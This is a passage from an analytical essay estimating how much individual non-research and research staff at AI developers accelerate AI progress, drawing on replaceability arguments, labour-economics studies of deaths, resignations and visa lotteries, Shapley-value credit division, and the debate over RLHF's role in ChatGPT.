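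A small difference in output can mean a larger difference in value. Christiano (2013), in draft notes on career choice, points out that a worker who does two thirds as much provides much less than two thirds of the value, because both workers take the same effort to train and manage. Suppose managing the recruiter uses up 9 of the 29 minutes, leaving 20. A replacement who did two thirds as much would add 19 minutes and also use up 9, leaving 10, or about half as much.

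### What the runner-up does instead

The displaced candidate can still work elsewhere. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who takes a job at one charity. The runner-up goes to a second charity, displacing a weaker candidate, who goes to a third. Each employer ends up slightly better off.

Chains between AI developers work the same way. Take the earlier recruiter worth 30 minutes a year and the runner-up worth 27. The runner-up joins a rival instead, taking a job from a recruiter worth 25, who moves to a third developer and displaces one worth 21. The last recruiter finds work at a bank. There are four ways to count what the first recruiter added:

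| Way of counting | What it subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 30 minutes |
| Single comparison | The runner-up's work in the same job | 3 minutes |
| Replacement level | The work of the weakest person who still gets a job in the field | 9 minutes |
| Full count | Everything that would have happened otherwise | 9 minutes, or fewer |

The full count adds the gains at each step, 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 minutes. It matches the replacement-level count because all three jobs matter equally here. If the jobs at the other two developers mattered half as much, the full count would be six minutes. Nobody can do a full count in practice, so an estimate has to use whichever of the other three counts comes closest to it.

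An informal simulation compared the single comparison, the naive count and the replacement-level count with the full count, over 10,000 choices between two invented fields. It assumed that talent was lognormal and that the best people held the most important jobs. The single comparison did badly when the fields differed only in size. When one field had 1,000 people and 100 jobs and the other had a tenth of each, the full count picked the larger field 49% of the time and the single comparison picked it 26% of the time. People ranked next to each other are further apart in ability in a small field, so each person looks harder to replace. The naive count did badly when jobs were scarce in one field and plentiful in the other. It picked the more competitive field 68% of the time, against 57% for the full count. The replacement-level count stayed within about four percentage points of the full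 count in every case.

The percentages could match even if the replacement-level count didn't lead to the same choice each time, and the simulation assumed that employers always hire the best person and never leave a post empty. Still, the simulation suggests that comparing a worker only with the runner-up, as in Sophie's example, tends to give too low a figure.

Christiano followed the chain of displaced workers to its limit in 2013. If each displaced person displaces another, the effect spreads across the whole economy, and the newcomer's contribution is about the same as that of any extra worker with the same skills, whichever job the newcomer took. The chain affects AI progress only while it stays among AI developers. A chain that starts with a recruiter probably leaves the industry after a step or two, because other companies need recruiters too, while one that starts with a researcher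 may stay for many steps.

### Hiring from rivals

The people AI developers want often have offers from several of them. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they rejected their offers. Kommersant, again relaying Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's engineers often come from competitors such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So a person who turns down one developer may speed up another by joining it instead.

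The table uses the recruiter and runner-up from above. When a rival loses one of them, it hires somebody from outside AI who is worth 25 minutes. The last column adds up the minutes at every developer, counting them equally and ignoring how progress at one company spreads to the others.

| Where the recruiter would otherwise work | Where the runner-up would otherwise work | Change at the company | Change at all developers together |
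|---|---|---|---|
| Outside AI | Outside AI | +3 minutes | +3 minutes |
| Outside AI | At a rival | +3 minutes | +5 minutes |
| At a rival | Outside AI | +3 minutes | −2 minutes |
| At a rival | At a rival | +3 minutes | 0 |

In the third row, the company gains three minutes by getting a 30-minute recruiter instead of a 27-minute one, but its rival loses five by replacing a 30-minute recruiter with a 25-minute one. The rival could hire the 27-minute runner-up instead, which would bring the total back to zero. If the rival's post stayed empty for a month, it would lose another two minutes in the first year.

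Researchers are the extreme case. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Meta offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of more than $100 million in 2025, and several left. The article quotes estimates that about 2,000 people worldwide can advance the leading models. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta doesn't add to that number, but the move can still change the pace of the field if the researcher gets more computing power at Meta or if it breaks up a team that worked well together.

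### What 80,000 Hours took back

80,000 Hours, which had done much to popularise the replaceability argument, withdrew part of it in 2015. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, it admitted that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, in which a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and apologised for perhaps having put people off jobs at organisations that do a lot of good.

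It gives reasons that appear above: the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the runner-up goes on to do something else. It accepts that true impact is smaller than direct impact but denies that this makes it negligible, since half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. It also makes a moral point that no estimate of minutes can settle. Most ethical theories that don't judge acts only by their results say that a person shouldn't do harm merely because somebody else would have done it.

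The 2015 post advises people to consider instead whether a job suits them, what they would learn and how much good the organisation does. That is sensible for comparing careers, but an estimate of one worker's contribution still needs to be discounted for what a replacement would have done.

### A crowded post and a scarce specialist

No AI developer appears to publish the number of people who apply for its jobs. Leon Staff, a staffing firm, puts acceptance rates for Anthropic's machine-learning research jobs below 1%, based on reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor, candidates' accounts and third-party estimates. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence of how easily a worker could be replaced. A 1% rate means 100 applicants per job, but it doesn't show how many of them could do the job, and the same people probably apply to several developers. The research jobs with the lowest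 acceptance rates may also be the hardest to fill.

So the inputs for the next table are guesses. All three workers have the recruiter's gross contribution of 29 minutes a year and would stay for three years.

| Job | Chance of filling it otherwise | Replacement's output | Delay | Net share | Net contribution a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office job with 300 qualified applicants | 100% | 96% | 1 month | 7% | 2 minutes |
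| Job with a short list of good candidates | 95% | 90% | 2 months | 19% | 6 minutes |
| Scarce specialist | 60% | 75% | 9 months | 66% | 19 minutes |

The specialist might be the lawyer who understands electricity regulation. She contributes about ten times as much as the first worker, although both achieve the same in the job. To get some idea of which row applies, Christiano suggests that an applicant ask the employer what its marginal hire is like, meaning the weakest person it would take on for this work, and how the applicant compares. If the employer describes a long list of strong people, the first row applies.

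A recruiter's effect is harder to estimate because the people they hire could have been replaced too. OpenAI has advertised for a *Principal Recruiter, Strategic AI Talent* to work on a small number of unusually important hires. Few people can do that job well, which suggests a high net share for OpenAI. But if most of the hires come from rivals, the gain for AI as a whole could be close to zero.

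Lazarus reports that OpenAI's residency programme takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and nobody from other AI developers. At the example company, 30 extra researchers of average ability would bring progress forward by about 29 hours a year. Some residents would have entered AI without the programme, so its net effect is smaller, but the rest add to the whole field's workforce.

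## What happens when workers leave, die or are hired by lottery

The net contributions in the last table depended on guesses about how quickly a company would fill a post and how good the replacement would be. Economists have evidence on both from other industries, much of it from cases where a firm lost or gained a worker by chance.

Ordinary comparisons between firms are misleading. An AI company that has just raised money hires recruiters and buys computing power in the same month, so if its models then improve quickly, the recruiters look more important than they were. Departures are also hard to interpret. Kuhn and Yu (2019) point out in *How Costly is Turnover?* that low productivity can cause workers to leave, so a firm with few sales and many resignations may be losing staff because its sales are poor.

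A death or a lottery avoids both problems if it is unrelated to how the firm was doing. Economists can then compare affected firms with similar unaffected ones. Suppose that firms in which somebody died shrink from 14 employees to 13.8 on average, while the others grow from 14 to 14.1. A death then reduces a firm's size by 0.3 employees on average, not 0.2, because the firm would otherwise have grown by 0.1. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the death. Economists can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before it.

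### Sudden deaths in small firms

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms where an employee died unexpectedly between 1980 and 2008. The firms had 3 to 30 full-time staff and averaged 14 employees. To exclude deaths the firm could have foreseen, the researchers counted only those of full-time workers under 65 who had no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education and similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year.

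On the first 1 July after the death, the firms had 0.34 fewer employees than the comparison firms. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the deaths were spread over the twelve months before the first count, 0.34 is roughly the average shortfall over the first year. Adding the second year's 0.12, the typical firm lost about five and a half months of work.

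Hiring closed most of the gap, but some of it closed because colleagues were each 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay at the firm. About 11% of the extra hiring was in a different line of work from the dead employee's, so some firms rearranged jobs instead of looking for an exact replacement.

Five and a half months is much longer than the two-month delay assumed for the recruiter with a short list of possible replacements. Using it in the net-share formula, with a replacement who is 90% as good and a three-year stay, gives a net share of 24%, or about seven minutes a year instead of six. This calculation sets the chance of filling the post to 100% because the five and a half months already include posts that stayed empty. The longer delay changes the result little because it is still short compared with the three-year stay.

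A company usually has a runner-up if its first choice turns down an offer, but it has to start looking for a replacement when an employee dies. The German delay is therefore a better guide to the effect of someone leaving an AI company suddenly than to the effect of someone deciding not to join.

A year after the death, the employee was 87 percentage points less likely to be at the firm than a comparison worker, because 13% of the comparison workers had left their firms by then. After five years, the gap was 57 points. An estimate of a worker's contributions over five years should allow for the chance that the worker would have left.

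### What a replacement costs

In the first year after a worker died, the remaining colleagues' earnings rose by €187 each, or about 0.7%. Their pay would not have changed if firms could hire equally good people from outside at the going rate. Over five years, the increases added up to €4,241 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual pay. They were larger for people in the same occupation, who could presumably cover some of the missing work.

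Jäger and colleagues used these pay rises to estimate the cost of replacing a worker. In their model, a firm that loses someone can hire a replacement or pay existing staff more to stay, and it does both until one more hire costs as much as keeping one more person. The size of the pay rises can therefore be used to estimate the cost of hiring, including the months before a newcomer is fully useful. Their estimates range from 1.5 to 2.8 times the worker's annual salary, or 0.65 times if part of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of employers usually put the cost at about one month's pay, but they may count only explicit expenses such as training courses.

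The upper end of the range depends heavily on the model. When Jäger and colleagues assumed stronger competition between the firms' products, which would fit other estimates for Germany, the cost rose to 4.4 salaries, but the model also gave a starting wage of minus €63,000. They chose weaker competition partly because it gave plausible wages. A simpler calculation, which divides the extra pay by the extra work from staff who stayed, gives about one annual salary per worker-year.

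Suppose a non-research worker costs the example company $500,000 a year, and replacing them costs 1.5 to 2.8 times that, or $750,000 to $1.4 million. If a fifth of that money would otherwise have been spent on research computing, as with the salesperson's revenue, the departure causes a one-time delay in progress of two and a half to four and a half minutes. This estimate leaves out the help a recruiter or accountant would have given researchers while the job was empty.

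Replacement costs were about twice as high in thin labour markets, where few people nearby did the same kind of work. This supports treating the lawyer who understands electricity regulation as more costly to replace than an office manager. But the underlying differences in pay between thin and thick markets were not statistically significant, so the factor of two is weak evidence.

The German data doesn't include sales or output. The workers who died were harder to replace than most AI staff would be, since they were 46 on average and had been at their firms for about nine years. At Anthropic, at least 82% of staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years.

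### Resignations with notice

Most people who leave a company resign, and they usually give notice. Kuhn and Yu studied such departures, nearly all from teams of two to seven, at 118 menswear shops in China, using 75,801 daily sales records from 2015 and 2016. Staff had to give two weeks' notice and almost always left when it ended, so any fall in sales during those two weeks resulted from the resignation rather than causing it.

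A resignation cost the firm as much as 63 days of the worker's wages. The losses came in four roughly equal parts. Sales fell around the time the worker gave notice, probably because colleagues were helping to find a replacement, and again just before the worker left, when morale seems to have suffered. They also fell while the shop was short of staff and after a new worker joined. Teams sold less for a while even if the new worker already had experience in the firm and the industry, so some of the loss came from learning to work together.

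Only a quarter of resignations left a shop short of staff. The firm used the notice period to hire and sent trained temporary workers to cover some of the remaining gaps. Almost two thirds of the total loss happened before the worker left.

Turnover cost the firm so little that it would have gained whenever a worker more than 2.3% less productive than average resigned. The same could be true of some office jobs at an AI company. A worker's departure can then speed up progress despite the disruption, even if the replacement is only slightly better.

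Kuhn and Yu's estimate of 63 days of wages is about a sixth of a salary, a small fraction of Jäger and colleagues' central estimates. The shop had two weeks to prepare, a constant flow of recruits and jobs that people learn quickly, whereas the German firm lost a long-serving worker without warning. The cost of losing a recruiter or accountant at an AI company probably falls in between, since their jobs take longer to learn than selling suits, but two weeks' notice is also customary in the United States. A company that hires a dozen people a day, as OpenAI planned to in 2026, should seldom be short of candidates for its ordinary jobs.

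At the example company, 63 days of a $500,000 salary is $86,000. If a fifth of that would otherwise have bought research computing, the accountant's resignation delays progress by 17 seconds. The time colleagues spend interviewing and training a replacement could have a larger effect, but those colleagues are mostly other accountants.

### Hiring by lottery

Losing a visa lottery resembles having a job offer fall through. H-1B visas let American companies employ skilled foreign workers for three years at a time. An employer applies for a particular person, and the government caps the number of new visas and holds a lottery when applications exceed the cap. Companies that lose can hire someone else, so comparing them with the winners shows how much difference one extra chosen worker makes beyond what the company could have done without that person.

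Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, matched the visa lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years with US tax and patent records. In those years the government accepted applications as they arrived and held a lottery only among those that arrived on the day it reached the limit. Nobody knew in advance which day that would be, so companies could not improve their chances by applying for more visas than they wanted.

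Winning one more visa displaced about 1.5 other workers at the firm. Doran and colleagues tried four other methods. A positive number in the last column means the visa made the firm larger.

| Comparison | Workers displaced per extra visa | Change in the firm's headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners and losers | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Firms that applied just before and just after visas ran out | 1.5 | −0.5 |
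| Winners of larger lotteries and a substitute comparison group | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Firms more and less exposed to changes in the visa limits | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| The same firm in years with more and fewer visas | 0.9 | +0.1 |

A displacement figure above 1 is strange if taken literally, since it means that hiring somebody made the firm smaller. The visa holder may have done more work than the people displaced, or the true figure may be closer to 1. Doran and colleagues generally can't rule out that the five methods measure the same number. If that number is about 1, a firm has about the same number of staff whether it wins or loses the visa lottery.

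Winning firms did not patent noticeably more either. There was some evidence that they made more profit and paid less per employee. Firms that use H-1B visas grow faster and innovate more than other firms, but Doran and colleagues conclude that this is because the firms differ in other ways.

These results are most relevant to technical support staff. Most applications listed the job as "systems analysis and programming", but the pay was closest to that of computer support specialists, technicians and systems administrators in the same state. If visa holders earned the usual wage for their work, few were doing creative research. A company that can't hire a particular network administrator probably hires another.

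### A second lottery with a different result

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) studied the first large-scale H-1B lottery, held in 2007. It found that winning firms hired more college-educated immigrants, grew and were more likely to survive. The paper's 2024 version found no evidence that these firms employed fewer college-educated Americans on balance.

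Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The lotteries attracted different firms. Doran and colleagues' main estimate covers only applications that arrived on the day the visas ran out, while the 2007 lottery was much larger. Mahajan and colleagues found stronger effects at small, productive firms that employ many skilled people, so a sample with more such firms would show more growth. The studies also measure slightly different outcomes. Doran and colleagues count every other worker at the firm, whereas the 2024 result on displacement is about Americans with degrees, so a firm that hired fewer foreigners on other visas could show displacement in the first measure but not the second.

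The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Doran and colleagues themselves estimated from larger lotteries that each visa displaced 0.7 workers, which leaves the firm 0.3 of a worker bigger. If the recruiter worth 29 minutes a year displaced 0.7 of an equally good recruiter, the example company would gain about nine minutes, and at 0.9 it would gain about three. If the recruiter displaced one full worker, the company would gain only the difference in quality between the two recruiters.

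An AI company resembles the firms in which Mahajan and colleagues found the strongest effects, except that it is no longer small. The resemblance matters most for jobs where the company can't find enough good people. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* also links a lower chance of winning visas to the survival of young technology firms. But those firms may fail for lack of staff, while a developer with billions of dollars can raise pay or open an office abroad before it reaches that point.

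Neither lottery study shows what the displaced workers did next, so neither can show how much the field as a whole gained.

### Good and bad managers

Managers have a measurable effect on other people's output. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) studied a technology-based services company where workers' output could be counted every day. The study covered 23,878 workers, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. Replacing a boss from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by at least 11%, more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. The average boss was about 1.75 times as productive as the average worker, and people with better bosses were less likely to leave.

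Suppose that these results apply to a head of recruiting at the example company who manages nine recruiters, each worth 29 minutes a year. At 1.75 times a recruiter's output, the manager's gross contribution is about 51 minutes a year. The net contribution is smaller because the company would otherwise have had another manager. If managers' quality follows a normal distribution, an 11% gap between the best and worst tenths means that one standard deviation is 3% to 4% of the team's output. A manager one standard deviation better than the replacement then adds 8 to 11 minutes a year.

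Replacing the worst worker with the best has a much larger effect when that worker manages nine researchers. An 11% improvement in the team's output gives the company the equivalent of one more researcher's working time, which brings progress forward by at least 96 minutes a year. Research managers are usually researchers themselves, but the people who choose, train and advise them are often not.

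The company Lazear and colleagues studied had daily counts of the work completed by call handlers and similar staff, but no such counts exist for people who decide which experiments to run. A manager can also raise a count by pushing for speed. Neither a lottery nor sudden deaths determined who worked for which boss, so the study's result depends on its statistical methods separating the effect of a good boss from that of a good team.

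The data on German deaths give some independent support. Colleagues' pay fell after a manager died, especially for those in other occupations, but rose after other staff died. Jäger and colleagues counted people as managers if their jobs involved planning work, managing supplies or checking quality, which describes many operations staff at an AI developer. The fall in pay suggests that colleagues were less useful without the manager, so the firm couldn't simply share out the manager's work. But few managers died, and the estimates are imprecise.

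### Inventors and scientists

Researchers seem to depend on each other even more than that. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2017) used tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012 to study the effects of an inventor's early death. A 2015 version of the paper reports 4,714 such deaths. Eight years after a death, the inventor's co-inventors earned 4% less than otherwise similar inventors, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%. Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption at the firm as the main cause. They attribute the loss to the breakup of close-knit teams, whose members had built up something together that a new partner couldn't replace.

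In the German firms, by contrast, a typical death raised colleagues' pay because they were substitutes for the person who died, but co-inventors lost income because their work complemented the dead inventor's. If a researcher at the example company had five close collaborators and each became 15% less productive after she left, the company would lose 0.75 of a researcher's working time, or 72 minutes of progress a year. That is more than the 58 minutes that one average researcher contributes. The number of collaborators is made up, the 15% drop took eight years to appear, and patents are a rough measure of progress. Still, it seems clear that losing a researcher can slow a company by more than the loss of her own work.

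This affects the value of some non-research staff. A human-resources adviser who persuades that researcher to stay saves the company the collaborators' 72 minutes a year and the cost of finding a replacement. If a recruiter hires her away from a rival, the rival's team may slow down by more than her new team speeds up, at least until she has built new partnerships.

Economists have also studied the loss of famous scientists. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang used sudden deaths, and Waldinger used dismissals by the Nazi government. Kuhn and Yu warn that such studies probably overstate the harm from ordinary departures, because stars are harder to replace than most people and firms can prepare for a resignation. For the same reason, famous scientists and inventors are poor models for an office manager.

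### What applies to a fast-growing AI developer

These studies are most useful for estimating how much more work a company gets done because a particular person works there. They measure headcount, pay, sales and patents, not how soon a technology reaches a given level, and none covers an AI developer. Estimating the effect on capabilities from these measures still depends on the formulas.

A worker in an ordinary non-research job seems to make a small net contribution. Doran and colleagues' results for support-type jobs, the delay in refilling posts in Germany and the small losses from resignations in the Chinese shops all support this. For the recruiter worth 29 minutes a year, these findings are consistent with a net contribution of about three to nine minutes. For specialists, managers and researchers, the evidence supports larger net contributions, though the estimates are less precise.

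Rapid growth might make people harder to replace, because a company that is already hiring as fast as it can has less room to fill another vacancy. Jäger and colleagues include this effect in their model and estimate it to be small. The average German firm in their data hired about 17 people a year for every 100 it had. Anthropic's headcount has grown about 2.7-fold a year, so it hired at least 170 for every 100, ten times the German rate. In the model, hiring ten times as fast raises the cost of one more hire by only 15%. That estimate is weak evidence about a company that hires thousands, because it comes from firms with 14 staff that made one or two unplanned hires.

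When computing is scarce, most vacancies matter less, but vacancies among the people who obtain machines matter more. If experiments are waiting for machines, an unfilled job in IT support or recruitment hardly delays them. But if the lawyer working on a data-centre permit resigns and this delays the centre's opening by a week, the example company loses about two and a half hours of progress. When she resigns could matter more than how good her successor is.

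AI agents probably also shorten the effective gap a missing worker leaves. The studies of German deaths, Chinese shops and visa lotteries all cover periods before 2017, when a small firm had to share a missing worker's tasks among colleagues. Agents can now do some of that work. This makes administrators easier to replace, but it doesn't help much in replacing negotiators or managers.

Well-known departures from AI companies are a poor substitute for these experiments. When Meta hired researchers from OpenAI in 2025, it chose people it thought unusually valuable, and OpenAI was also hiring, raising money and buying computing power at the time, so comparing OpenAI's progress before and after would not isolate the effect of losing them. A company could get better evidence from its own records by comparing teams that lost a chosen candidate in a visa lottery with teams whose candidates got visas,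 and by checking how long each post stayed empty. Even a large developer would have too few cases to detect an effect on its models, but it could measure the delay and the quality of the replacement, which are the two numbers most needed for the net estimate.

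## Dividing credit for joint progress

Each of the contributions estimated so far can be correct while their sum is far more than the progress the company made.

The recruiter's 29 minutes, for instance, come from the work six researchers do in the extra month they gain by arriving early. Crediting the recruiter and the researchers separately counts those minutes twice.

### Removing people one at a time

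Suppose a researcher, a data-centre engineer and an operations manager together produce 12 units of progress in a year. Without the manager, parts arrive late and the machines stand idle half the time, so the researcher and the engineer produce only 6. Any group missing the researcher or the engineer produces nothing, because research needs both ideas and machines to test them on.

If the researcher leaves, all 12 units disappear, so the researcher gets credit for 12 under "progress without this person". The engineer also gets 12, and the manager gets 6. The credits add up to 30, although the company made only 12 units of progress. This method counts six of those units three times because they need all three people, and the other six twice because they need two.

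The overcount grows with the number of indispensable people. In Kremer's O-ring model, where one failed task can ruin the product, 50 workers could each claim credit for the company's whole output.

Removal can also give too little credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. Without either man, the world would still have had the other's calculus, so removal gives neither of them any credit for an invention that mattered a great deal.

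### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint product. Applied to the three people, it credits each with the progress their arrival would add if they joined the company one after another. That amount depends on the order, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Engineer adds | Manager adds |
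|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, engineer, manager | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Researcher, manager, engineer | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Engineer, researcher, manager | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Engineer, manager, researcher | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager, researcher, engineer | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Manager, engineer, researcher | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The averages, 5, 5 and 2, are the Shapley values, and they add up to 12. A quicker way to get them here is to split the six units that need only the researcher and the engineer between those two, three each, and the other six among all three people, two each.

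For any number of people *n*, where *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* produces by itself, person *i* gets

φᵢ = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) lists four properties, and only this formula has all four. The credits add up to the total, people who add the same to every group get the same credit, someone who adds nothing to any group gets none, and the credits from two separate projects can be added together.

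Removal values are useful for deciding how hard to try to keep someone, and Shapley values for dividing credit. If the engineer has an offer from a rival, the company needs to know that its output would fall by 12 units without her. Relying on her Shapley value of 5 would lead it to do too little to keep her. But the company can't use removal values to divide a bonus pool, because the three people's values add up to 30 units and the total output is only 12. Their Shapley values add up to 12.

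### Should Shapley values guide a choice?

Sempere argues for using Shapley values in decisions with an example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both their donations and produces 15 units of good. Each could instead fund a separate project that produces 10. If each donor counts the good that would be lost without their donation, each gets 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to fund the separate projects.

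The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this works only while both donors are still deciding. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by giving elsewhere. If she makes a simple use of the Shapley value, she gives elsewhere, and the world is five units worse off. Ord suggested treating decisions that others have already made as fixed, and using Shapley values only for those still open. Sempere replied that this invites manipulation, since Bob could commit early to his favourite project to attract Alice's money.

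That reply has some force among large donors, who watch each other and deal with each other repeatedly. It has little force for an accountant considering a job at an AI developer with 5,000 employees, because hardly anybody there will change their plans in response to the accountant's choice.

Derek Parfit had already argued against a simpler method, equal shares, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do this, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. The fifth person's equal share of the 100 lives would be 20, so someone who maximises their share joins, and the ten die even though the miners would have been saved anyway. In another case, the lift needs all four people available, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere instead. An equal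 share is now 25 lives, so that person leaves, and 100 people die to save 50. Parfit concluded that people should ignore shares and do whatever saves the most lives.

Sempere argues that Shapley values pass both tests if the calculation includes what each person could do alone. In the first case, the fifth person's value is 28 if they go elsewhere and 26 if they join. In the second, it is 62.5 if they join and 50 if they leave. These are the right choices, but the Shapley value isn't needed to find them. The only thing that changes between the two options is the total number of lives saved, by 10 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the formula divides that change by the number of people. Comparing the totals directly, which is Parfit's rule, gives the same answer with less effort.

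Shapley values also depend on whether a group counts as one participant or several. Suppose the operations manager's job takes two people, and the company loses the extra six units if either is missing. Four people now split those units, 1.5 each, so the two operations staff together get 3 instead of 2 for the same work. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders bring 500,000 more people to be vaccinated in an Indian state. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one body, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary organisations.

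If one post has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, the Shapley value gives the employer 75% of what the post achieves and each applicant 8.3%, including the two who are not hired. Removal gives each applicant nothing, because another applicant would fill the post, which is the replaceability argument.

Calculating a Shapley value for one of the example company's 5,000 employees would also require knowing what every possible group of employees could produce without the rest, such as all the researchers and half the recruiters with no lawyers. Nobody can supply those figures, so the better number for someone deciding about a job is the difference their choice makes, with realistic assumptions about how others would respond. Shapley values are more useful for a small group making a plan together, or for dividing credit afterwards.

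### Contributions that matter only past a threshold

A small contribution may seem to make no difference. If the example company can buy research machines only in blocks of $100 million, the salesperson who adds $2 million to the computing budget will almost certainly not change how many blocks it buys.

Parfit called it a mistake to ignore small chances of large effects. His example is an American presidential election, where one vote in a large, closely contested state has perhaps a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result. If electing the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit per person. Voting is worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half of what the voter gives up to vote.

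The same calculation works for machines. If the company's budget is equally likely to be anywhere between one $100 million block and the next, an extra $2 million has a one in 50 chance of letting it buy another block. The expected effect is $2 million of machines, the same as if the company could buy them one at a time. The philosopher Shelly Kagan generalised this argument in 2011. If many people together make a difference, then at some point one more person must have made one, and someone who doesn't know where the thresholds are should expect to add the average.

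Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objects that people often know enough to see that they are nowhere near a threshold. Firms' stocks and tolerance for some waste absorb small changes, so the chance of triggering a large effect can be far below the average. The disagreement is partly about facts, and for the machines we can calculate who is right. The case least favourable to the salesperson is one in which the company expects its budget to end up exactly halfway between two blocks. Suppose its forecasting errors follow a normal distribution.

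| Typical error in the budget forecast | Expected extra machines from $2 million |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Practically none |
| $25 million | $0.9 million |
| $50 million | Nearly $2 million |

The expected-value argument holds, so the salesperson's 32 minutes don't need to be reduced to account for thresholds. Budolfson would be right if the company could forecast its budget to within $10 million. But even a $50 million error is half a percent of its research computing budget, and no company whose revenue multiplies within a year forecasts that precisely.

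Slack matters more for small time savings. Suppose an office manager saves each of the 2,000 researchers five seconds a day, which none of them notices. Over 250 working days that adds up to about 690 hours, worth 33 minutes of progress at the rate used for the support worker. Parfit would not object to counting effects that nobody notices. He imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of the men, but together the thousand pints relieve their thirst.

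Unlike the water, which does reach the men, the five seconds saved may not speed up the research at all. A researcher who runs an experiment overnight gets the result in the morning whether she started it at 17:00 or five seconds earlier. Occasionally the five seconds let someone get the last free machine of the day, which saves hours, but nobody knows whether those cases make up for the rest. A researcher with a lot of idle time in the day also has little use for a few more seconds. Half an hour a year is therefore closer to an upper limit for such work than to an average.

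### Work that others would soon have done

A discovery can be important even if the discoverer hardly changed when it arrived. The estimate that the engineer's 1% computing trick gained four days assumed that her colleagues would otherwise have needed four days of work to make the same progress.

Suppose instead that a colleague, working on something else, would have stumbled on the same trick three months later. Models that the company finishes during those three months still benefit fully. After that, the engineer's only lasting contribution is what the company gained from having the trick early. If the trick also reduces the compute needed for experiments by 1%, the company improves 0.3% faster under Greenblatt's central exponents. Over three months, it gains about six and a half hours, roughly one-fifteenth of the earlier four days.

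Most inventions probably lie between these two cases, and the length of the delay matters more than the importance of the idea. A modest trick that nobody else would have found for two years could bring progress forward more than a famous one that three other teams were about to publish.

Neither method of dividing credit is a good guide for teams considering the same idea. Say the discovery is worth 8 units, each attempt uses resources worth 2 and has an even chance of success, and the attempts are independent. One team then produces a net 2 units on average, two teams also produce 2, and three teams produce only 1. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of a third of a unit, which suggests that all three should carry on. Under removal, each team's credit is minus one, because the other two would do better without it. But if all three stop for that reason, they produce nothing. The teams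 have to decide together who will try.

### The argument over RLHF and ChatGPT

The best-documented dispute about one person's effect on AI progress concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, as a step towards making AI systems safe. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, argued that the work had sped up AI progress a great deal.

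Habryka thought ChatGPT had the same effect on AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020.

Christiano disputed both. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have been about as successful. In a rough comparison of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and one with RLHF, he found a modest difference. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was built for conversation and easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The public would have noticed sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

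He also objected that Habryka's way of giving credit would add up to far more than 100%. He said OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the training of GPT-3 had all affected investment in AI, and their shares of the variation had to total 100%. Another commenter pointed out that the effects of removing each cause separately can add up to more than the total effect, as when neither of two founders would have started a company without the other.

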